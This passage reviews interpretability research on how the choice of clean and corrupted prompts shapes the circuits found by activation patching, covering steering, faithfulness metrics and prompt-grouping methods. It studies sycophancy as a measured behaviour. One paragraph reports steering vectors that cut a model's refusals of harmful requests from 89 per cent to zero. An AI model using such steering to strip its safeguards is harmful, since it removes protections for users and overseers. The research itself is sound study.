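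To decide where to patch, Im and colleagues trained a small network to adjust one model's activations until its output resembled the output for the other prompt. The adjustments that mattered most were often at the question and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and indentation. The researchers then patched those positions in the original model and measured

recovery = 1 − KL(after patching) / KL(before patching)

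where KL is the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those for the other prompt. In an invented case, a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would be a recovery of 20 per cent.

Patching only the filler tokens recovered 11.4 per cent for Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3 per cent for DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2 per cent for Gemma and 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek. These figures were about 2.3 to 8.1 times those from patching the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

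The controls show that these positions carry more of the suggestion's influence than most. But patching them leaves over 80 per cent of the difference unexplained. One likely reason is that the suggestion stays in its prompt, where later layers can still access it directly. The measure also averages over the whole response, so it mostly reflects changes in wording and gives little weight to the verdict.

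The comparison is also broader than it needs to be. The added sentence introduces an opinion, but it also introduces a user who speaks in the first person and expresses curiosity. Replacing "in the wrong" with "in the right" would change only the opinion. The two prompts would probably also have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could patch the suggestion itself.

### What an edited prompt still lacks

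Datasets designed for patching meet much stricter conditions than CHIVE's edits. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025), each prompt contains every fact needed for the answer and has a counterfactual instruction that should reverse that answer. The tokens of the two instructions line up, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed.

The randomNum case shows how much work it would take to make a prompt pair for circuit analysis. Gemma makes the mistake even without the surrounding script, so a researcher could start with just the function. Renaming the parameters would keep the token positions aligned, since "max", "min", "a" and "b" are probably one token each, but adding a comment would shift them.

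Existing ways of handling unequal lengths are hard to apply to such prompts. *What's in a Name?* (2026) replaces drug names with partly or wholly invented ones. It keeps only sets in which every version has the same token count and the probability gap exceeds 0.1, which left 168 sets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead matches positions proportionally between section headings that both prompts share, but a pasted script or a chat seldom has them.

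The pair would also need an answer that a logit difference can measure, whereas CHIVE judges a whole response of up to 500 tokens. The researcher could fix the start of the response, for example as "randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to", and compare the logits of "9" and the first token of "11". But Gemma normally works through the function before it gives the range. Forcing an immediate answer might change how often it makes the mistake, so the researcher would have to measure the rate again for both prompts.

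One pair is also too few to find a circuit. CHIVE explains one prompt at a time, so a researcher would have to write many similar functions and check that Gemma misreads them for the same reason.

Finally, someone has to choose which edit to use as the contrast. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" removes the misleading meaning, while renaming them "multiplier" and "offset" also supplies a correct one. Both edits nearly eliminate the mistake, but patching with the second could also pick up components that use the helpful names. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that designing a counterfactual that isolates a suspected cause is often difficult.

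## How much the circuit depends on the pairs

Two researchers studying the same mistake could choose different valid edits as their contrast, and they might find different circuits. To learn how much their results might differ, one can rerun the search with the same model and method, changing only the prompts.

### Replacing the contrasting prompts

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, did this with circuits that they use for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features and the links between them. The method links a feature at one layer to a feature at a later one if both are active on the same prompt and have roughly the same direction in the residual stream. It then scores each link:

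score = P(link | target prompts) − P(link | contrasting prompts)

Here *P* is the share of prompts on which the link appears. The 30 highest-scoring links form the circuit. The steering vector for each layer is the average direction of the circuit's features at that layer.

The method compares two sets of prompts without pairing them one to one, and it uses no patching. The contrasting set still serves the same purpose as a corrupted prompt, because any link equally common in both sets scores zero.

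The experiment covered two behaviours, toxicity and sycophancy, in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The target prompts for toxicity were toxic openings of web texts. For sycophancy, they were multiple-choice questions in which a user first states an opinion the model can echo. The researchers kept these prompts and replaced the contrasting ones.

They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard overlap, the same measure that Seth and colleagues used to compare circuits from different samples:

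J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of 30 links share 10, they have 50 different links in total, so J = 10/50 = 0.2. The researchers also measured the cosine between the steering vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the table, the effect of steering is the fall in the average toxicity score or in the probability of the sycophantic answer. All overlaps and cosines are relative to the first row.

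| Contrasting prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Cosine | Effect | Sycophancy: overlap | Cosine | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New draw of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Target and contrasting prompts both redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

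Each circuit has 30 links, so an overlap of 0.07 means that only four links stayed the same after the change to general web text. Steering still reduced toxicity, but by less than with the original set. That difference could be due to chance, because the test used 50 toxic prompts and the effect typically varied by about 0.20 between prompts.

For sycophancy, none of the original links remained in the circuit when Wikipedia or web text replaced the contrasting prompts, and steering stopped working. This happened because unrelated text doesn't cancel links for features that the paired prompts share, such as multiple-choice format. Suppose a format link appears on every target prompt, and a link for agreeing with the user appears on 60 per cent of them. If the contrasting prompts are also multiple-choice questions, and 20 per cent of them show the agreement link, the format link scores 1 −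 1 = 0 and the agreement link scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Against Wikipedia text, which has neither link, they score 1 and 0.6, so format links take the places in the circuit that agreement links should have.

Toxic web text differs from ordinary text mainly in its toxicity, so many kinds of ordinary text can serve as the contrast. Sycophancy is harder to isolate because it depends on how the model uses one sentence in a highly structured prompt.

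Saadatinia and colleagues emphasise that the steering vectors changed less than the links, and attribute this to the averaging. That is plausible, but a cosine of 0.60 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. The vectors from two sycophancy circuits with no links in common still had a cosine of about 0.33, and one of those circuits had no effect on sycophancy. Vectors built this way apparently resemble each other somewhat, whatever they represent.

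The second row is the most worrying for anyone who generates prompts automatically. With a new draw of contrasting prompts of the same kind, only 10 of the 30 sycophancy links remained and the effect fell by four-fifths. That drop is too large to be chance, because the effect on sycophancy varies very little between prompts. The paper does not explain the drop, and says elsewhere that redrawing the examples leaves the vectors and the effect unchanged. The last row supports the claim about the effect, but the second row contradicts it.

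For refusal, the researchers designed a much closer contrast. They used the same harmful request in both prompts and gave one of them a system prompt that made the model comply. The resulting vectors reduced refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 89 per cent to zero. However, the researchers also read the activations at a different position, the first token of the response, so the result doesn't show how much the closer contrast contributed.

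### New words in the same template

Sensitivity to the prompts might occur only with a method that doesn't use patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this possibility with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' patching algorithm, on the copying task described earlier, in which a model has to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text.

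They divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and took 703 lowercase words from each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition mixed words from all four. For each condition, they drew three separate sets of sequences and found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

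Two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. At 0.39, two circuits of equal size would share little more than half their connections. Circuits from different bands had an overlap of 0.37 in the largest model. In that model, drawing new words of the same frequency therefore changed much of the circuit, and changing the frequency as well made only a small further difference.

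In the largest model, three runs on the same band agreed on only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections that any of them found. This matters for anyone who publishes a list of connections found with one set of pairs. The researchers recommend doing at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most runs find.

### Whether different connections mean different mechanisms

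The paper's title states its conclusion, that the circuits differ in their connections but carry out the same computation. The best evidence is that circuits usually work on words from other bands. In the largest model, a circuit predicted the right token in 88 per cent of sequences from its own condition and 86 per cent of those from the others. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions also performed almost as well as a whole circuit in every model except the smallest.

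Another piece of evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those described as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, which appears to prove that the specific connections are useful on every band.

But in all five models, these gains match the whole gap between the common connections and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every remaining connection in the circuit, including those shared with up to three other conditions. If so, it repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer and doesn't isolate the connections found in only one band.

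Circuits also transfer better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands were right on 92 per cent of sequences from the two more common bands, but circuits found on the more common bands were right on only 72 per cent of sequences from the rarer ones. According to the paper, this is because the circuits for rare words are larger and include most of the connections required for common words. A researcher who used only common words would therefore miss connections required for rare ones. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits also transferred well overall, but the difference was mostly in the opposite direction.

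The researchers also swapped activations between sequences from different bands at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94 per cent of the time. The swap worked best late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then, the activation may already contain the finished answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent answers the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how they reach those answers.

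A control experiment makes the overall conclusion more credible. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. Separate tests on six of these models confirmed that copying relies on attention heads and recall on MLP layers.

Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore tell apart mechanisms as distinct as these, but they might miss a subtler difference.

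### New wording and a new order of names

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) reach the apparently opposite conclusion that none of the three models they studied (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B) has a single circuit for the indirect-object task.

Their method, ACC++, finds a circuit for each prompt separately and needs no corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly affect the score of the right name and works backwards. For each attention head it reaches, it splits the match between query and key into separate directions and estimates how much each earlier component contributes along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to the word it was attending to. The removed contributions, which the paper calls signals, become part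 of the circuit.

The researchers wrote 15 versions of the sentence, each with the indirect object as either the first or the second name. With 100 examples of each combination, they had 3,000 prompts. They traced every prompt the model answered correctly and grouped the resulting circuits by Jaccard distance (1 − J).

The circuits grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small, they split clearly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by the wording of the sentence and hardly at all by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither property separated them cleanly, and circuits for the same wording differed almost as much as circuits in general.

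The groups were most distinct when the comparison included the signals, and less distinct when it included only components or connections. The same connection can therefore carry different information on different prompts.

The two papers are compatible because they vary and measure different things. Changing the words in the copying task leaves the rule and the position of the answer unchanged. Reversing two names changes the answer's position, and Wang and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 small uses position as well as identity to find the answer, so one would expect a split by name order in that model.

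Franco and colleagues examine what a circuit contains, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tests whether it still works on other prompts. In the copying task, circuits differed consistently between bands but still transferred, so the groups in the indirect-object task don't by themselves prove that the model has several mechanisms. Showing that would require testing a circuit from one group on prompts from another. However, the copying study treats each connection as a single unit, so it could miss two different signals travelling along the same connection. The paper acknowledges that it didn't look for differences at that level.

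New vocabulary in the pairs probably changes the circuit's list of connections more than the explanation of how it works, while a new sentence structure may change both. Which structures matter depends on the model, so a set of templates that gives one consistent circuit in Pythia-160M might mix two circuits in GPT-2 small. Some newer methods therefore divide a dataset before looking for circuits.

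### Nine rewordings of one question

If different prompts give different circuits, one can also generate several prompts and keep the circuit that works best. Wu and Barez (2026) do this in *Query Circuits* for individual multiple-choice questions from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from nine subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections by their count.

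The corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The model can no longer relate the options to the question, so patching finds the connections that do this. MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, instead keeps the question and changes the option labels from letters to numbers. On the same questions, patching with MIB's edit mostly finds the connections that match an answer to its label.

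Replacing the whole question changes many things at once. For a question about a patient with leg pain, it removes the medical facts, the patient's history and the grammar of the original sentences, so components that handle any of these can enter the circuit. The replacement will also rarely have the same number of tokens as the original, so aligning the two prompts from the end would match the options but not the questions.

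GPT-4o then rewrites the original question in nine ways. The corrupted prompt can stay the same because it doesn't contain the question. The experiment in *CircuitSteer* instead kept the target prompts fixed and changed the contrast.

Wu and Barez use attribution patching with integrated gradients to score every connection for the original question and each paraphrase, and form a circuit from the highest-scoring connections in each case. They test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the most faithful one. A paraphrase that distorts the question does little harm, because they won't select a poor circuit. The main drawback is that each circuit takes about 132 seconds instead of 9.5.

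On MMLU, the selected circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.6 with 5,000 connections, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections, or 51.7 per cent, to match that. Averaging the scores over the question and its paraphrases gave no improvement over the question alone. The benefit therefore comes from having ten different circuits to choose from rather than from more precise scores.

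Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the result even when the differences between them are random. Suppose each circuit's faithfulness were equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.66. The average would be 0.33, but the best of ten would average 0.66 × 10/11 = 0.60. Some of the reported improvement could come from this selection effect, because the circuit is chosen and scored on the same question.

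Wu and Barez tested this explanation with several controls. The best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections, so luck alone is not enough. Adding random noise to the original scores, or randomly replacing some of the connections, also showed some promise on the astronomy questions, though less than paraphrasing did. Paraphrases seem to be a good source of variation, but part of their advantage comes from more attempts. Scoring the selected circuit on a paraphrase not used to select it would show how large that part is.

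The selected circuits overlap, so they are not just unrelated sets of connections that happen to give the right answer. In one example from the indirect-object task, the researchers compared seven circuits of 500 connections each in GPT-2 small. Six came from individual prompts and one from an average over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 connections, while seven random sets of 500 would almost certainly share none. Another 23 connections were in every circuit except the one found on the original prompt, so a search using only that prompt would have missed them.

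### When the model does better without the question

Wu and Barez also changed the definition of faithfulness, because the usual one gave values far outside the range from 0 to 1. In the notation used earlier, where *m(M)* is the full model's score, *m(C)* the circuit's and *m(∅)* the score on the corrupted prompt, their version is

NDF = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1)

The abbreviation stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it is at least as far from the full model as the corrupted prompt is. They illustrate it with three marketing questions. The first three numeric columns below give the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three.

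| Question | Full model, original question | Full model, question replaced | Circuit | Usual faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The table also shows problems with the pairs. On the first question, the model doesn't favour the right option even in the clean prompt, so there is no correct behaviour to explain. On the second, it favours the right option more strongly without the question than with it. Only the third pair works roughly as intended, though the model still clearly prefers the right option without the question, perhaps because it favours that option's position in the list.

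Most studies of patching would discard the first two pairs. Wu and Barez average over all the questions in each dataset, so their results include pairs like these. The new measure is more stable, but it ignores signs, so the second circuit gets a respectable 0.68 on a pair in which the corruption improved the answer. The usual formula gave 1.32, which would at least have prompted someone to check the pair.

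### What faithfulness says about the pairs

A faithfulness score measures how much of the difference in a model's output between two prompts a circuit reproduces. For a multiple-choice question, one circuit could score 0.9 when the corruption replaces the question, and a different circuit could score 0.9 when the corruption changes the labels. Both scores would be correct, but the researcher couldn't tell from them which contrast fits the research question.

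For the same reason, confounding needn't lower the score, even on new pairs, if they come from the same template or language model.

A low score can result from a failed search rather than bad pairs. With the original MMLU questions, the search found only poor circuits of 5,000 connections, although much better circuits of that size existed for the same questions and corrupted prompts.

The score also depends on how strict the test is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the largest model answered correctly about 12 per cent of the time when the researchers restored only the connections common to all five conditions. When they also restored every other outgoing connection from the same components, as many studies do, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent on the same prompts.

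If the clean and corrupted scores are far enough apart and in the right order, high faithfulness under a strict test shows that the prompts differ in a way that affects the model's answer, and that the circuit carries most of that effect. To find out whether the effect is the intended one, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same corrupted prompts.

One check is to score the circuit again with a different corruption that should isolate the same information. Another is to try to change the behaviour directly by steering with the circuit. In the sycophancy experiment, for example, a circuit could be entirely faithful to the difference between multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia text, but steering with it leaves sycophancy unchanged, which shows that the contrast was faulty.

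Wu and Barez ran a similar test on gender bias in GPT-2 small. For each of 32 prompts, they took the most and least faithful of ten circuits and switched off the gender-related features they found in each. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the most faithful circuits and 0.23 for the least faithful.

Faithfulness was therefore a good guide to which circuit was more useful. But all ten circuits came from the same kind of contrast, so the test doesn't compare ways of making pairs. One pair contrasts "The doctor said that" with "The woman said that". This edit adds an explicit gender and removes the profession, and even a perfectly faithful circuit wouldn't separate the effects of these two changes.

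## Circuit discovery that does not assume one mechanism per task

Wu and Barez found a circuit for each question, and Franco and colleagues found one for each prompt. Most studies find a single circuit for hundreds of prompts, which makes sense only if the model handles them all in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests that assumption. It also proposes a method, DCD, that sorts prompts into groups and finds a circuit for each group.

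### What averaging assumes

In the usual workflow, a researcher names a task, collects examples, scores every connection on each example and averages the scores:

s(connection) = (1/N) Σ s(connection, example)

The connections with the highest averages form the circuit. This procedure always returns exactly one circuit and does not test whether the model uses the same mechanism for all the examples.

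Suppose that 50 of 100 prompts use connection A and the other 50 use connection B. Each connection scores 1 on the prompts that use it and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.5, so the search includes both, and the circuit works on all 100 prompts even though no prompt uses both connections. If only five prompts used B and the other 95 used A, B would average 0.05 and the search would probably leave it out. The circuit would still work on the 95 prompts that use A.

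Scores can also differ in sign, because a connection may help on some examples of a task and hurt on others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between circuit-finding methods in which one team noticed this. The team removed connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the data, and its circuits matched the full models closely. But if a score changes sign because the model has two ways of doing the task, removing the connection also removes evidence of the difference between them.

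### Two tasks in one circuit

To test whether averaging can hide a mixture, the DCD researchers combined several tasks: the indirect-object task, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and should then complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. For each circuit, they selected 5 per cent of the connections using attribution patching with integrated gradients.

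In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and a researcher could not tell from these scores that it combined two tasks. Of its connections, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, 28 per cent in both and 2 per cent in neither.

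This doesn't always happen. With ordinary attribution patching, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The 5 per cent size limit is also generous. It allows about 50,000 of Llama's roughly one million connections, and a tighter limit might not leave enough room for both tasks.

### Testing 136 pairs of variants

The researchers then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. They compared two variants only if these differed in one respect, such as the length of the list. For each pair, they tested the circuit from variant *i* on the prompts of variant *j* and compared it with variant *j*'s own circuit:

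shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit j, prompts j) − f(circuit i, prompts j)

Here *f* is faithfulness. A small shortfall could be due to chance, so the researchers estimated a noise threshold for each variant. They drew two random samples from the variant's 200 test prompts, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differed between them. They did this 2,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded both variants' thresholds. The median threshold was 0.056.

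| Task | What varies | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Number or order of names, an extra sentence, active or passive, names or letters | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | Length of the list, position of the queried box, punctuation, letters or colours | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | Two or three numbers, symbols or words, phrasing | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | Length of the pattern to match | 9 | 0 | 0 |
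| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The researchers excluded one more pair, which compared boxes labelled with letters and with colours in Qwen. The noise threshold for the colour prompts was about 1.22, larger than the whole distance between a useless circuit and a perfect one, so no plausible shortfall could have exceeded it.

The cause was that Qwen's logit difference was almost the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. The circuit from the letter prompts scored 2.49 on the colour prompts, and the colour prompts' own circuit scored 0.57. Qwen chose the correct object from two options only 57 per cent of the time, which left little correct behaviour to explain. Excluding the pair was reasonable. Checking the logit differences, as CircuitKIT does, could have caught the problem before the search.

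### How strong the evidence is

The researchers treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, compare names with letters. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. But the letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person" and the name prompts end in "gave a drink to", so the two sets also differ in the word at the position where the model makes its prediction.

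Three other pairs are more convincing because their prompts have the same form. Each prompt lists eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which box the question asks about. All three failures involve the last box. Qwen's circuit for the first box scored at least 0.68 on questions about the first seven boxes but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where that variant's own circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full table shows 0.80.)

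The 86 one-way failures are harder to interpret. The paper suggests that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two partly overlap. Some of the shortfalls are tiny. On the addition task, none is larger than about 0.03, and the circuits that failed still scored at least 0.90. Other failures probably come from a poor circuit search. Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes scored 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.82 on lists of other lengths. It did about as well or better on those other lengths, but all six of its pairs count as one-way failures because the other circuits were better.

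The noise threshold also leaves out variation from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, since it covers only the choice of test prompts. Changing the prompts used to find a circuit can change the circuit considerably, even when the template stays the same. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The median for pairs of variants was 0.54 if they transferred both ways, 0.55 if they transferred one way and 0.45 if they failed both ways. The researchers could measure this variation by finding a second circuit from new prompts of the same variant and testing how far it falls short of the first.

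### How DCD forms its groups

DCD itself only requires that some grouping step come before the search. The version that the researchers tested, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every connection on each example separately, without averaging.
2. For each example, find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, ignoring signs. Record 1 for these connections and 0 for the rest.
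3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of connections that vary most between examples.
4. Sort the examples into K groups with k-means, which puts each example in the group whose average is nearest.
5. Run the usual search on each group and return K circuits.

Suppose a model has four connections, and they score 8, 1.95, 0.04 and 0.01 on one example. The first two account for 9.95 of the total of 10, so the record is 1, 1, 0, 0. A second example with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 6 and 3.93 gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and would probably join another group. A third with scores of 4, −5.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gives the same record as the first, even though the second connection helps in the first example and hurts in the third. The researchers report similar results when they skip the second step, so losing the sign of the scores may not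 matter much in their data.

The software can choose K, the number of groups, using the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are with how compact they would be in random data. It picks the smallest K for which adding another group brings no clear improvement.

When the researchers mixed whole tasks, every group in all three models contained examples from only one task. GPT-2 small's mixture, for instance, split into four indirect-object groups and three sequence groups. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on both tasks.

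Within tasks, DCD-Cluster had mixed results. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, between 87 and 100 per cent of the examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, where random grouping would give 50 per cent. Four of the seven also produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

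Separating names from letters is weak evidence, since a program that only looked at the words could do it. Random groups don't control for that, and grouping the prompts by their text would be a better comparison. The groups for box position are stronger evidence because the wording doesn't reveal the position. In Qwen, one group contained 54 questions, all about the first box, and another contained 58, 56 of them about the last box.

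### Why the corrupted prompt defines the task

DCD computes its scores from pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so its groups depend on how the pairs were made. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) states that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the indirect-object task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from simply producing the right name.

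Attribution patching scores a component by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted activations by a gradient. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, its score is zero, however much the model relies on it.

One of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions states that salmon meat is pink and then asks what colour it is. The table shows two corruptions of this question.

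| | Clean prompt | Symbols changed | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A grey, B black, C white, D pink | 1 grey, 2 black, 3 white, 4 pink | A grey, B black, C pink, D white |
| Correct answer | D | 4 | C |
| What stays the same | | Pink is correct and comes fourth | Pink is correct, and the labels are A to D |
| What the circuit explains | | How the model finds the label of the fourth option | How the model finds where pink is in the list and passes this on to the answer |

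Suppose one attention head carries "fourth option" to the end of the prompt. Changing the symbols doesn't change the head's output, so its score is about zero. Changing the order makes the head carry "third option" instead, so it scores highly. A second head that reads the label beside the chosen option would score highly in both cases, because the label changes each time.

Neither circuit would explain how the model works out that the answer is pink, since the answer is pink in every prompt. The benchmark also has a corruption that changes pink to yellow in both the statement and option D. The answer remains D, so the logit difference would compare D with itself and measure nothing.

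Mueller and colleagues provide evidence that models represent the correct answer's position and its label separately. Some of their corrupted prompts reorder the options and replace the letters A to D with random ones, such as E, Z, F and L. The answer to the salmon question is then the third option, labelled F. Patching only its position into the clean run should make the model answer C, the third label in the clean prompt, while patching the label should make it answer F. After they trained a method to find the relevant directions in the activations, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 91 per cent of the time for position and 100 per cent for the label, each at the best layer.

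Their benchmark fixes the corrupted prompt for every example to compare methods fairly, and Arad and colleagues kept the same pairs in their competition. The scores therefore measure how well a method finds the circuit behind a given contrast, but not whether the contrast suits the research question.

### What grouping leaves to people

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* argues that a circuit's boundaries should come from the model's computation instead of a predefined task. Its method, DCD, groups the examples in a given pool based on the data, but people still make the other decisions, including which examples go into the pool.

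The pool depends on what the researchers count as the same task. In "John gave a drink to", Mary receives the drink. In the passive variant, "John was given drink by", Mary gives it. The paper says that these variants preserve the roles of giver and recipient, but the passive reverses them. The two sentences belong to one task only if a person defines the task as predicting the name that hasn't been repeated, which is a reasonable definition.

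The overall result also depends on how many variants of each kind there are. Eight box positions give 28 possible pairs and seven list lengths give 21, so these two kinds account for 98 of the 136 pairs. With more sequence variants and fewer lists, far more of the pairs might have transferred both ways.

Even the groups can depend on what else is in the pool. Llama's circuits for the first and last boxes failed in both directions. DCD-Cluster separated the two kinds of question when the pool contained only box positions. When the pool also contained other tasks, the paper's breakdown puts both kinds in the same group, although a later passage describes them as separate.

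People choose the output measure as well. The transfer test uses the logit difference and counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots the full model passes. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight boxes passed on lists of two with a score of 1.98, almost twice the full model's effect. Mueller and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using two measures, one for how well a circuit does the task and one for how closely it matches the full model. By the second measure, a score of 1.98 would be about as bad as 0.02.

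For the tests within tasks, the researchers set the number of groups themselves to match the number of variants, because the gap statistic typically chose ten groups where there were two or three variants. They argue that DCD-Cluster still had no information about which variant any example came from, and that the random groups had the same advantage. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know the right number. The researchers acknowledge that choosing it automatically is an open problem.

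A person also has to read the examples or interpret the circuit to work out what each group has in common. The researchers leave this to future work, along with how to assign new prompts to groups. They describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, although the method's name suggests a stronger claim.

The researchers also wrote a separate corruption rule for each task, and sometimes for each variant, so the groups may partly reflect these rules. In most indirect-object prompts, the rule replaces one name, but in prompts with three people it replaces two. The three-person prompts formed their own group in all three models, perhaps because replacing two names changes the activations at more positions.

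The repeated sequences gave a similar result. One rule applies to patterns of two tokens, and another to patterns of three and four. In GPT-2 small and Llama, the two-token prompts formed their own group, while the three- and four-token prompts were mixed together. But all the sequence circuits transferred in both directions, so by the paper's own test there was no difference in mechanism. The simpler structure of the two-token prompts could explain the split equally well. In Qwen, the three kinds of prompt didn't separate at all.

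Algorithms that need only clean prompts would avoid the choice of corruption, but they find a broader set of components. The researchers don't discuss whether their groups would stay the same under a different corruption. Grouping the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with the symbols changed and once with the order changed, would test this directly.
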